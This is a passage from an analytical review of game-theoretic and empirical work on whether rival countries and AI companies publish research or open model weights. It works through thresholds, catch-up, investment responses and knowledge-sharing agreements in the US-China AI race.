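The threshold for one country depends on the other's absorptive capacity, so the two countries can have different thresholds. A leader already knows most of what a follower publishes. Suppose it can turn only a tenth of that research into new capability, while the follower can use half of the leader's. The threshold is then 0.4 for the follower and still 2 for the leader. If β = 1 for both, publishing raises the follower's payoff by about 1.2 and would lower the leader's by about 1.9, so only the follower publishes.

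The difference is sharper in the catch-up form, where the leader learns nothing from the follower, so any positive β is enough for the follower to publish. A leader that publishes exposes everything it has built up. With θ = 1 and equal investment from now on, a lead of 20 is worth θ × 20/(r + δ) = 20/0.25 = 80 in total if the leader publishes nothing. If it publishes everything and the follower closes a quarter of the gap each year, the lead is worth 20/(0.25 + 0.25) = 40.

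Mladenovic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that leaves out time. Each player, a company or a country, chooses whether to publish. Publishing brings a gain from the outside community but helps each rival. The race is winner-takes-all, so a player's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival. A player publishes if the community gain is larger than the improvement in the best rival's position.

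Suppose that A stands at 100, B at 90 and C at 60, and that if C publishes, C gains 3, A gains 1 and B gains 6. C then stands at 63 and its best rival, A, at 101. C's deficit falls from 40 to 38, so publishing helps C even though B gains twice as much. If B had started at 98, it would have reached 104 and become the best rival, and C's deficit would have grown to 41. Mladenovic and colleagues warn that their results are highly sensitive to such changes in who the best rival is. With only two countries the best rival cannot change, but the problem matters if a company in a third country could overtake the leader by using what the follower publishes.

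With two players, payoffs in this model add up to zero, because one player's lead is the other's lag. Publishing can't make both better off, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. The linear game has a dilemma because its payoffs do not add up to zero. Capability is useful in itself, so shared research can benefit both countries. Even with b = 0, both would do better if both published, because each would then spend less trying to get ahead. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress, and one of their corollaries implies that total progress can be at its maximum even when a player stays closed. But if all the gains from publishing are positive, as in their discussion, every publication adds to total progress, so any equilibrium in which a player stays closed falls short of the maximum.

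Weaker developers also have a commercial reason to publish. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that shares revenue with a company adapting its model. If the model is weak, few companies would adapt it at full cost, so the developer makes it more open to lower their costs. A strong model earns enough from subscriptions and licences for the developer to keep it closed. In this setting, leaders stay closed because openness would reduce their revenue, even if no rival learned anything from it.

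### What the rival would learn anyway

The threshold assumes that a rival can get a country's research only if the country publishes it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) instead assumes that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the same capability. A state agency might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, or use a comparable foreign release. Commey treats the time until an actor finds a substitute as random, with a constant rate λ, so the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, which means they wait just over a year on average. Publishing the model after one year would give them only 39% of its value beyond what they could already expect to have, and after two years 15%. Commey assumes these rates and does not measure them.

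Adding this to the linear game changes the condition for publishing to

β > a₂θ/(r + δ + λ)

The only disadvantage of publishing is now that the rival gets the knowledge sooner. With λ = 0.95, the threshold falls from 2 to about 0.42. A country with poor security, or one whose discoveries others soon repeat, therefore gives up little by publishing. This holds only if the rival's chance of finding a substitute doesn't depend on whether the country publishes. If the rival's quickest route is distillation, the country can slow it down by restricting access to the hosted model as well.

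Commey also shows that withholding a model affects the people who defend computer systems. They often have fewer alternatives than attackers do, and in the baseline their λ is 0.70. Withholding then gives attackers a head start on average. But publication would also help opportunistic criminals who have almost no other route to the model, so the defenders' disadvantage doesn't make publication the better policy overall. In Commey's simulations, each of four release policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, is best for some parameter values.

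### What openness earns a company

Companies rarely publish all or nothing, and what they release today affects what they can earn later. The two-period model of Xu and colleagues, first posted in October 2025, separates the immediate effects from the later ones. An established developer sets its licence fee and level of openness. A second company adapts the model for its users and gets better at working with it the more it does so. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model. Published tools and documentation make the first model easier to adapt, but they also make it easier to switch to the competitor.

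The customer stays only if its experience with the first model saves it at least as much as the published material would save it on the competitor's model. The established developer therefore has three sensible strategies. If experience saves the customer little, the developer can publish everything, charge a high fee and let the customer leave. If experience saves more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less to make switching harder. If experience saves a lot, it charges a low fee to build up use, which lets it publish more and still keep the customer.

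Openness therefore falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable. In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, where openness can range from 0 to 1.5, their formulas imply that it drops from 1.5 to about 0.32 when the strength of learning passes 0.19, rises gradually to 0.42, then jumps to about 1.14 at 0.24. No single β could describe this developer, because the benefit of publishing depends on what its customers have already learned. The paper holds the quality of the underlying models fixed, so it explains competition for customers better than a race to build capability.

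In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) try to measure the value of openness. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on its weights, licence, data, architecture, and how freely others could fine-tune and run it. They measured adoption by counting the developers who built on each model on Hugging Face each month.

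Models that were more open attracted more developers, but the effect shrank as quality rose. On a quality index from 0 to 1, the effect was strongly positive at the median of 0.17, zero at about 0.43 and negative above that. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models need so much computing power that few people can run them, which makes open access less useful. Models with 100 more developers also tended to have successors that scored about 0.05 higher, a large difference when the average score was around 0.25.

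They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. For the companies' choices to be profitable, the rest has to come from long-term gains, as developers' work improves later models and those models attract more developers. Qwen was the only owner with a clear short-term return. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

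If the same proportion held in the linear game, immediate benefits would cover 45% of the threshold of 2, or 0.9. The long-run part of β would have to supply the remaining 1.1, which would require outsiders to return about 0.18 units of capability for every unit published.

The estimate is less certain than it looks because Jamison and Yu inferred the costs of openness by assuming that each company chose its openness to maximise profit. If a company published because its founder believed in open science, or because its government encouraged it, their method would count that as expected long-run profit. To infer the costs, they also set the short-term value of an adopter at 2.5, but then used those costs to estimate the same value at 0.03. Repeating the two steps until the values agreed proved numerically unstable. As they point out, their data leave out closed models, so the data can't show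 what a company would have earned by staying closed. Their evidence that adoption helps later models is more direct, but it rests on only 62 pairs of successive models.

Both the theory and the data suggest that a company should publish less as it nears the frontier, and Jamison and Yu find that openness declines there. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is harder to explain. It ranked third on a leading capability index in July 2026, yet Moonshot announced it as an open model, with the weights to follow. Moonshot may have expected to earn most of its money by running the model for customers, since few of them could run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters themselves.

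### What two open releases did to closed-model companies

The releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 show what happens to companies that sell closed models when a rival publishes a model close to their own. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga, compares the two. R1 came out in January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. Over the days when investors reacted, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because cheap models seemed to need fewer chips. Companies that sold closed models lost much less: Alphabet fell 4.2%, and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, fell 2.1%.

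When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, the largest losses were in China. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which also publish open models, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Futures linked to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic 1.8%, though trading was thin. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a lot of tokens, so it was not a bargain like R1. Taboga argues that investors saw it as one more good supplier at an existing price. That was bad news for companies selling similar models without a large cloud business or customer base.

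These price movements don't isolate the effect of the releases. Both came during earnings seasons, and the second also coincided with a fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran.

On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of tokens in January 2025 and 62% a year later, but only 23% by July 2026. Their share fell because total use grew even faster than their own traffic, which rose almost fortyfold after R1's release, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Open models therefore took most of the growth, but the closed companies did not lose their existing business. These figures probably overstate how easily customers switch, since OpenRouter's users have already chosen a service that makes switching simple.

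Closed companies responded partly by publishing. OpenAI released gpt-oss and Google released Gemma, but both kept their best models closed. The threshold would suggest this, because rivals learn little from a model they can already match. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released within days of K3, moved to the top of the index.

American companies' AI prices also fell. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026) that OpenAI cut the output price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $30 to $20 in August 2026, Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI credited more efficient models, and Anthropic said it wanted to give business customers predictable costs. Many commentators instead credited competition from Chinese models and among the American companies. But Moonshot had raised the price of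 K3 more than 3.5 times over the previous Kimi model, so K3 was hardly part of a price war.

In the linear game, a rival's publication can only help the country that reads it. These events show that a free model also reduces what other companies can charge, which the game leaves out. To include this effect, a modeller could subtract an amount proportional to the rival's published research from a closed company's payoff. For a country, much of that loss would cancel out, because its own users save what its companies lose by charging them less. The remaining loss is the profit its companies lose abroad.

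### When a government chooses

Mladenovic and colleagues allow the players in their model to be countries, but the other models and the data describe companies that want customers and profit. A government would have different goals, so its β and θ could both be larger.

The benefits of publishing would include influence. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) argues that the two countries increasingly compete over the global AI ecosystem. Both governments' action plans call for open models, a change of direction for the US. If businesses abroad build on a country's models, that may help that country's companies, technical standards and diplomacy, although a single developer would capture only part of the benefit.

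Publishing could also harm national security. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report, that rival countries could use published American models to strengthen their military and intelligence services. Published weights could also undercut American controls on chip exports. A company that publishes a model bears little of this harm. In Commey's model, a laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of the harm that falls on it, whereas a social planner counts all of the harm and all of the benefits to users.

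A company and its government can therefore disagree about the same release. Suppose β is 1 for both, but the company minds the other country's progress only a quarter as much as its government does (θ = 0.25). The company's threshold is 0.5, so it publishes. The government's threshold is 2, so it would block the release. If the government also valued the influence it would gain at 1.5, its β would be 2.5 and it would approve. A similar tension exists in China, where officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

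The decision to publish also depends on patience. A start-up that needs money soon may discount the future at 30% a year, which would lower its threshold from 2 to 1 because it cares less about losing ground later. But it would also give less weight to the long-run benefits that Jamison and Yu consider decisive. A government that expects to compete for decades would give more weight to both the later losses and the long-run benefits.

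A government also views competition between its own companies differently than the companies do. If Moonshot's release takes customers from Zhipu, much of Moonshot's gain is, for China, a transfer between two Chinese companies. A government may therefore favor a release that hurts some of its own industry if it also gives domestic users a better model and wins customers abroad.

A government can publish some research and keep the rest secret. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a possible American policy that encourages open weights up to some level of capability and protects the most advanced models as national security assets. The linear game supports a policy of this kind. Its threshold applies to each result separately, so a country should publish results its rival could learn little from and withhold those that would help the rival most. To do that, officials would need to know what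 the rival already has, but they can't see inside its laboratories.

Governments act mostly through rules and money, and companies adjust to both. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a requirement to publish everything can make a developer give up on keeping its customer. It then raises its fee, which can reduce use of the model by more than the extra openness increases it. Subsidies can also reduce openness. In one of their examples, the government pays customers 0.5 for each unit of use. Within a certain range of learning, the developer responds by raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and publishing less. A government that wanted more openness would therefore have to consider how developers earn their money.

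## What happens when rivalry or absorptive capacity rises?

Economists answer this kind of question with comparative statics, which means changing one parameter, solving the model again and comparing the two equilibria. Ideally they would use a single model in which the United States and China choose their investment over time, learn from open knowledge and lose by falling behind, and would solve it for both open-loop and Markov perfect equilibria. No published model seems to do all of this.

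*Agreements Have a Clock* comes closest, but its countries choose only whether to pause or advance. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) simulates the US, China, India, Germany and Russia, each following a fixed rule instead of choosing a strategy. A country with a small share of the world's AI returns tends to raise its investment, and one with heavy losses has a 10% chance of quitting each month. In ten runs, the US reached "domination" ten times, China nine times and Germany seven times, often in the same run, so the term cannot mean beating the others. The formulas also make a country's returns fall as its investment rises. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) includes investment and foreign rivals in a causal-loop diagram, which shows what influences what but has no equations.

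| Model | Main ingredients | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Two countries, own research, catch-up, a contest for control | A choice of how much to invest, a comparison of the two equilibria |
| *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* | The US and China by name, investment, laggards that quit | Equilibrium, open knowledge |
| Sytsma | Two economies, leads that feed on themselves | Strategies |
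| van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw | Two countries, investment, a loss from lagging, both equilibria | AI, open knowledge |
| Hattori and Tanaka | Research spending, spillovers, both equilibria | Countries, any loss from lagging beyond lost profit |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A capability race, a loss when the rival advances, Markov perfect equilibrium | Absorption, a cost of investing, open-loop equilibrium |
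| *The Power Game* | Investment, payoffs that depend on the gap, Markov perfect equilibrium | Countries, open knowledge |
| Mladenovic and colleagues | A choice of openness, a loss from lagging | Time |

The two earlier worked examples, one with a quadratic position term and one with a linear term, together cover most of these ingredients. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimated.

### Stronger rivalry

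In the quadratic example, each country wants to lead by 10, and q sets how much it minds falling short. The table shows the effect of doubling q.

| | q = 0.03 | q = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop investment when level | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Markov perfect investment when level | 1.0 | 1.79 |
| Extra investment for each unit of lag (Markov perfect) | 0.05 | 0.085 |
| Years for a gap to halve (Markov perfect) | 2.3 | 1.9 |
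| Each country's yearly loss when level (Markov perfect) | 2.0 | 4.6 |

When rivalry rises enough to double the value of a unit of lead, open-loop investment also doubles, because the rival's path does not change in response. Markov perfect investment rises by only 79%, because each country expects its rival to react more sharply to any lead, so a lead disappears sooner. The gap between the two equilibria widens from 20% to 34%, so whether countries can see and respond to each other's progress matters more when rivalry is stronger.

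Both countries spend more, so neither gets ahead. The yearly loss rises from 2.0 to 4.6, with 1.5 of the increase due to a stronger dislike of parity and 1.1 to the extra spending.

A government could also want a larger lead without becoming more sensitive to each unit of lag. If both countries want to lead by 20 instead of 10 and q stays at 0.03, investment doubles in both equilibria, to 2.0 and 2.4. The response to a lag stays at 0.05, so gaps close no faster than before. Observers can't tell from higher spending alone whether governments want a larger lead or have become more sensitive to lag. How the countries react to a change in the gap would be better evidence.

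In the linear example, rivalry raises investment by an amount that depends on how much the rival learns. With the earlier numbers (b = 1, and c(r + δ) = 1), country 1 invests

u₁ = 1 + θ(1 − a₂s₁)

If θ rises from 1 to 2, a country that publishes nothing raises its investment from 2 to 3. A country that publishes everything raises it only from 1.5 to 2 if its rival's absorptive capacity is 0.5, and from 1.1 to 1.2 if that capacity is 0.9. If the rival could absorb everything, rivalry would have no effect on investment, because research would not improve the country's position relative to its rival. Leaks have the same effect as publication in this model, so a country that cannot keep its research secret has little reason to spend more out of fear of its rival.

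Rivalry also reduces openness. A country publishes only when the benefit per unit exceeds a₂θ/(r + δ), which is 2 when θ = 1 and 3 when θ = 1.5. If, as before, the benefit falls evenly from 3 for the first results a country publishes to 1 for the last, then raising θ from 1 to 1.5 takes the country from publishing half of its research to none, and raises its investment from about 2.06 to 2.5. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the US and China are not yet in a race to AGI, partly because many frontier models have open weights, which would be quite unlikely in an actual race. On this view, openness is a sign of how strong the rivalry is, whether or not it also affects the rivalry.

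### Easier catch-up

Suppose both countries publish everything in the quadratic example, and whichever is behind closes 17.5% of the gap each year (a = 0.175). This changes only the rate at which a lead shrinks by itself, from δ = 0.2 to δ + a = 0.375. Because a lead costs as much to build as before but doesn't last as long, investment at parity falls from 1.2 to 0.71 in the open-loop equilibrium and from 1.0 to 0.65 in the Markov perfect equilibrium.

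The laggard also responds less to being behind, adding 0.033 for each unit of lag instead of 0.05, because some of the gap will close without its effort. The gap still halves sooner, in 1.6 years instead of 2.3, and each country's yearly loss falls from 2.0 to 1.7. But the capability at which they settle falls from 5 to 3.3, and they recover none of that drop, because in the catch-up form countries with equal capability have nothing to learn from each other.

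Raising the discount rate r from 5% to 15% also lowers Markov perfect investment from 1.0 to 0.76, but hardly changes the time a gap takes to halve.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, applies the same logic to theft. If a rival can steal the weights of the country that wins the race to AGI, winning is worth less and losing hurts less. Better security therefore gives both countries more reason to race. In the quadratic example, ending all catch-up would raise investment by about half, from 0.65 to 1.0. Better security could still be worthwhile overall, since a country might accept a more expensive race to keep others from getting its most dangerous models.

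Catch-up also weakens the motive to build capability for direct use, which the quadratic example leaves out. Suppose a unit of capability provides direct use worth 1 a year. Its lifetime value is 1/(r + δ) = 4 to a country that will stay ahead, but only 1/(r + δ + a), or about 2.35, to a country that will stay behind, because each unit the follower builds reduces what it would otherwise have absorbed for free. The follower therefore has more reason to wait than the leader does.

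Some models fix the effect of spillovers on long-run research almost by definition. In one of Hattori and Tanaka's examples, two firms do research to lower their production costs, which would otherwise rise at a rate δ. Costs stay constant only if each firm's own research plus a fraction of the other's equals δ. If δ is 0.2, each firm does 0.2 units of research in the long run when the fraction is zero, and 0.133 when it is one half. The type of equilibrium and the strength of competition affect the level at which costs settle but not these amounts of research, which is why Hattori and Tanaka compare the two equilibria at a given cost level. If this set-up were used to model two countries, rivalry would have no effect on long-run investment, but that result would come from the growth equation rather than from anything about the countries.

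### When absorbing takes research of its own

The fall in investment depends on assuming that absorbing others' knowledge requires no research of one's own. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm learns from others partly by doing research itself, and this can make investment rise instead.

In the linear example, let each unit that country 1 invests add 0.25 to its absorptive capacity. Country 2 invests 1.5 and publishes all of it, for reasons outside the game, and country 1 publishes nothing. Country 1's yearly addition to its capability is

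u₁ + (0.25u₁) × 1.5 = 1.375u₁

Each unit of investment now adds 1.375 units of capability. A unit of capability is worth 8 to country 1, so the country invests until 4u₁ = 8 × 1.375, which gives u₁ = 2.75. Without the effect on absorption, it would invest 2.

Country 2 will not keep investing 1.5, though, because country 1 can now absorb more of what it publishes, which leaves country 2 with less to gain from research. When both countries adjust, country 1 invests 2.67 and country 2 invests 1.33. Country 1's lead settles at about 11, compared with 6 if its absorptive capacity were fixed at 0.5. The country that publishes contributes to its rival's lead, and contributes more when the rival works harder at learning.

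The effect is larger if both countries publish everything. Each then invests 2.67, compared with 2 if both stay closed and 1.5 if both publish and absorbing the knowledge takes no research. Open knowledge therefore raises research spending when using it takes research and lowers it otherwise.

"Higher absorptive capacity" can therefore describe two different changes. A country might become better at using outside knowledge whatever it spends, for example because its engineers get better software. That does not change its own investment in the linear example, and it lowers the investment of a rival that publishes. Or its own research might come to matter more for what it can learn, which raises its investment. A modeller has to know which change a policy causes to predict its effect. Cheap software for running open models probably causes the first, while a frontier that only people who train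 large models can understand causes the second.

### Close races and discouraged laggards

So far, a laggard in the quadratic example always invests more than a leader. Economists who study innovation by firms have often found the opposite, and their explanation depends on what the laggard gains by catching up to the leader.

Aghion, Harris, Howitt and colleagues (2001), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, assume that a laggard must catch up with the leader's technology before it can compete for the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader earns 10 a year, a laggard earns nothing, and two level firms earn 4 each. Pulling ahead then adds 6 a year, and drawing level adds 4. If fiercer competition between level firms cuts their earnings to 1 each, pulling ahead adds 9 and drawing level adds only 1. Fiercer competition therefore makes level firms try harder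 to pull ahead and laggards try less hard to catch up.

A small version of the game shows the sizes of these effects. Each player chooses the yearly rate at which it advances a step, so a rate of 0.5 means that a step takes two years on average. A rate of n costs (c/2)n² a year, with c = 40, and the discount rate is 5%. A laggard can always copy the step before last, so a leader cannot get more than one step ahead and does no research until its rival catches up. The laggard also catches up by imitation, without any effort, at a rate of h a year. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) includes the same imitation term and describes it as a standard feature of this literature.

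In the Markov perfect equilibrium, a level player chooses

n = √((r + h)² + 2(π₊ − π₀)/c) − (r + h)

and a laggard chooses

x = √((r + h + n)² + n² + 2(π₀ − π₋)/c) − (r + h + n)

where π₊, π₀ and π₋ are the yearly payoffs from being ahead, level and behind.

| Payoff ahead, level, behind | Imitation rate (h) | Level player's rate | Laggard's own rate | Share of time level | Frontier steps per year |
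|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 18% | 0.22 |
| 10, 4, −3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 10, 4, 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 10, 4, 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 80% | 0.22 |

In the second row, fiercer competition makes players work harder when they are level and less hard when they are behind. They therefore spend less time level, and the frontier moves slightly more slowly overall.

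The third row adds a penalty of 3 a year for being behind. The laggard works harder, raising its rate from 0.32 to 0.40, and gaps are shorter. This is the main reason to be careful about applying the results to countries. A government that fears for its security can't avoid further losses by leaving, as a firm that falls far behind in a market can, and it may find a large lag worse than a small one.

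With imitation, both players do less research of their own, as in the quadratic example with catch-up, but they spend more time level, which is when the frontier moves. At an imitation rate of 0.3, the second effect is larger and the frontier speeds up from 0.24 to 0.27 steps a year. At a rate of 1, it slows to 0.22. Aghion, Harris and their co-authors also find in their model that a little imitation almost always raises growth and too much lowers it.

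Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tested the theory on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted each industry's patents, weighting each one by how often later patents cited it, and measured competition as one minus the average profit margin. Innovation rose with competition until margins fell to about 5%, then declined. To check that competition was driving innovation and not the other way round, they used policy changes that had little to do with innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and the curve hardly moved. The data also supported the theory's predictions that technological gaps between firms grow with competition and that the curve is steeper in industries where firms have similar technology. Research spending followed the same curve, but the sample was smaller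 and the result was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence about firms such as British brewers and steelmakers. It is much weaker evidence about two governments, because it includes no player that would spend more out of fear if it fell behind. It applies better to the companies inside each country.

In this model, a country discouraged by its lag invests less but never stops, since a small amount of research costs almost nothing. It would stop only if it also faced a fixed cost, such as the price of keeping a competitive cluster and research team. With the threshold prize from earlier, one more unit of capability is worth 1 to a level country, 0.79 to one that is 10 behind and 0.42 to one that is 20 behind. If c = 1, a country that invests the best amount makes a net gain of half the square of that value, which is 0.5, 0.31 and 0.09 respectively. A fixed cost of 0.2 would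 therefore stop the country that is 20 behind but not the one that is 10 behind. In the linear and quadratic examples, a large lag never lowers the value of a unit, so it can't make a country stop by itself.

In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with pacing, the firm behind always races at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause. But development costs nothing in their model, which removes the main reason for the follower to give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people played companies competing for technological supremacy. Those who fell behind chose the faster, unsafe option more often. That option also paid more in each round, so a player who had lost hope of winning had no reason to slow down. The experiment therefore shows that lagging makes people take more risks, but not that they would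 pay to stay in a race they were losing.

Diminishing returns can also keep a laggard in the race. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) derives conditions under which developers that are behind on some ability catch up. Catching up is more likely if progress is still easier for developers that are behind, if rankings reward improvement strongly, and if costs do not rise too quickly with investment. The paper assumes that developers play a Nash equilibrium in every period and does not solve the full dynamic game, so its laggards do not consider whether competing over the whole race is worthwhile.

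All of this concerns what countries would do, which may differ from what would be good for them. Lawfare published an argument that racing would be exactly the wrong choice for both the US and China even if they were neck and neck. That is compatible with the escape effect, because two evenly matched countries may each spend the most when they have the most to gain by agreeing not to.

### Do open models slow a race between governments?

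Commentators disagree about whether open models speed up or slow down a race, partly because they are considering different players. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024), a LessWrong post, considers a single company that sells a closed model while a free one is available. A customer pays only for what the closed model adds. If the free model is worth 10 a day and the closed one 15, the company can charge 5. Upgrading to a model worth 18 lets it charge 8, a gain of 3.

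If the free model improves to 12, the company can charge 3 without the upgrade and 6 with it, so the gain is still 3. If the free model improves to 16, the company earns nothing without the upgrade and 2 with it, so the gain falls to 2. Better open models therefore either reduce the incentive to train a better closed model or leave it unchanged. The economic model has only one closed company and omits how open models make training cheaper, as jessicata acknowledges.

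The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* argues that China is using the same mechanism as a strategy, removing the profit that makes reaching the frontier worthwhile instead of racing American laboratories to it. The evidence so far does not show much of this effect. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, demand for compute did not fall after R1's release, and many customers kept paying several times the price of an open model. But demand for AI was already growing quickly, so spending might have been even higher without R1. The paper also warns that US laboratories could lose their protection if a future open model passed the closed frontier and stayed cheap.

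Governments invest for different reasons than companies do. A free model lowers what a company can charge, but not the value a government puts on being ahead of its rival. For governments, a free model mainly affects how long a lead lasts and how far behind the laggard is. The quadratic example captures the first of these effects, and in it open knowledge slows the race.

Open models could have the opposite effect on a government that had given up. In the example with a fixed cost, a country 20 behind stops investing. If a published model cuts its lag to 10, investing becomes worthwhile again. The leader then has a new rival, and the leader's own next unit of capability is worth more too. In the example with steps, the frontier can move faster even though each player does less research. So "speeding up the race" could mean higher spending, faster progress at the frontier or more countries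 taking part, and open models can raise some of these while lowering others.

Whether open models weaken or intensify the race probably depends on how far behind the laggard is. If both countries would invest anyway, open models mostly shorten leads, which weakens the incentive to invest. Open models are most likely to intensify the race when a country has dropped out. The first case fits the US and China better because both are already spending heavily, but the second could apply to a third country.

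### Unequal countries

So far, the two countries have had the same costs and abilities. Export controls on chips raise one country's investment cost, because it has to pay more for compute or use worse chips. The next table raises country 2's cost in the quadratic example from c = 1 to c = 2, and then adds catch-up at the same rate as before. All figures are for the Markov perfect equilibrium after the gap has settled.

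| | Country 1's investment | Country 2's investment | Country 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Country 2's cost doubles | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Country 2's cost doubles, with catch-up (a = 0.175) | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

Country 2 cuts its investment by less than half, because being behind makes it try harder. Country 1 invests a little less, because it is closer to the lead it wants. Catch-up then removes more than half of country 1's lead, and country 2 gets about 27% of its new capability from country 1's published work. But both countries end up with less capability than they would without catch-up, with country 1 falling from 4.5 to 3.1 and country 2 from 2.9 to 2.4.

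In the linear example, the leader's decision to publish matters more. If country 2's cost doubles and neither country publishes, country 1 invests 2, country 2 invests 1, and country 1's lead settles at 5. If country 1 instead publishes everything and country 2 has an absorptive capacity of 0.5, country 1 invests only 1.5. Country 2 gains 1 from its own research and 0.75 from country 1's, and ends up 1.25 ahead. This could not happen in the catch-up form, because country 2 invests less than country 1.

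Now suppose that country 2, which has the higher cost, publishes everything, while country 1 publishes nothing and has more engineers and compute with which to use the results. Raising country 1's absorptive capacity from 0.5 to 0.8 increases its lead from 8.1 to 9.4, partly because country 1 learns more and partly because country 2 cuts its investment from 0.75 to 0.6. The minimum benefit, β, that would justify publishing for country 2 also rises from 2 to 3.2. Country 2's higher cost doesn't affect this threshold, because the threshold applies to each unit of research after the country has paid for it.

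Export controls may change more than the cost of investment. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that after the controls, Chinese developers increased their activity in open-source language-model projects substantially more than American developers did. A model would predict this for a country whose own research had become more expensive relative to open knowledge. China's government was also promoting open models for other reasons, so the controls need not have caused all of the change. The paper also cites earlier research that found the controls pushed China to develop substitutes at home. If those substitutes become good enough, c falls again and the lead shrinks.

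A government that wants to lengthen its lead can try to slow the follower's own research, for example with chip controls, or slow diffusion with better security. *Agreements Have a Clock* compares the two with a simple rule for constant research speeds. A 10% cut in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time by about a tenth of the calendar lag, while a 10% cut in diffusion lengthens it by about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a catch-up time of 12 months and a lag of six, each adds about 0.6 months. If the lag is four months, security adds 0.8 months and chip controls 0.4, and these figures swap if the lag is eight months. In the paper's full model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, a smaller increase than from halving diffusion. None of these figures includes the effect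 of the leader easing off or the follower trying harder, both of which happen in the quadratic example.

### The effects of each change

The table lists the direction of each effect in the examples, and an assumption under which it would be different.

| Change | Effect on investment | Effect on the gap | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry weight rises | Both countries invest more | Closes faster with the quadratic term, no change with the linear one | Each further unit of lag hurts less than the last, so laggards ease off and gaps last longer |
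| Discount rate rises | Both invest less | Hardly changes | Only patient countries can keep an agreement to spend less |
| Catch-up becomes easier | Both invest less | Closes faster | Absorption takes own research, or a laggard that had given up comes back |
| Own research matters more for absorption | The country that is learning invests more, and a rival that publishes invests less | Moves in favour of the country that is learning | Anyone can use published knowledge without effort |
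| One country's cost of investment rises | That country invests less, and its rival invests the same or slightly less | Moves in the rival's favour | The rival publishes everything and the follower can use it even when ahead |
| Being level pays less | Level countries invest more, laggards less | Lasts longer | Being behind is painful enough to make laggards try harder |

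## Can the two countries keep up a deal to share knowledge and slow the race?

In the linear publishing game, both countries gain if both publish, but each gains more by closing its own research. No court can enforce an agreement between them, so an agreement lasts only if a country would lose more than it gains by breaking it. The countries can arrange this themselves if each makes its future behaviour depend on whether the other has kept the agreement.

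### Punishing a broken promise

The simplest strategy of this kind is the grim trigger: cooperate until the other country defects, then stop cooperating for good. In the publishing game, each country averages 4.5 if both publish, 8 if it alone closes its research, and 0 if both do. Suppose that a country needs L years to notice that its rival has stopped publishing and to respond. The defector then collects 8 for L years and 0 afterwards, an average of

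8 × (1 − e^(−rL))

At a discount rate of 5%, this stays below 4.5 if L is under about 16.5 years, so a grim trigger would easily sustain the deal. At 30%, the limit on L drops to about 2.8 years.

Fudenberg and Maskin, who studied such strategies in general, credit the idea to James Friedman. He showed that players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game if they threaten to return to that equilibrium when someone deviates.

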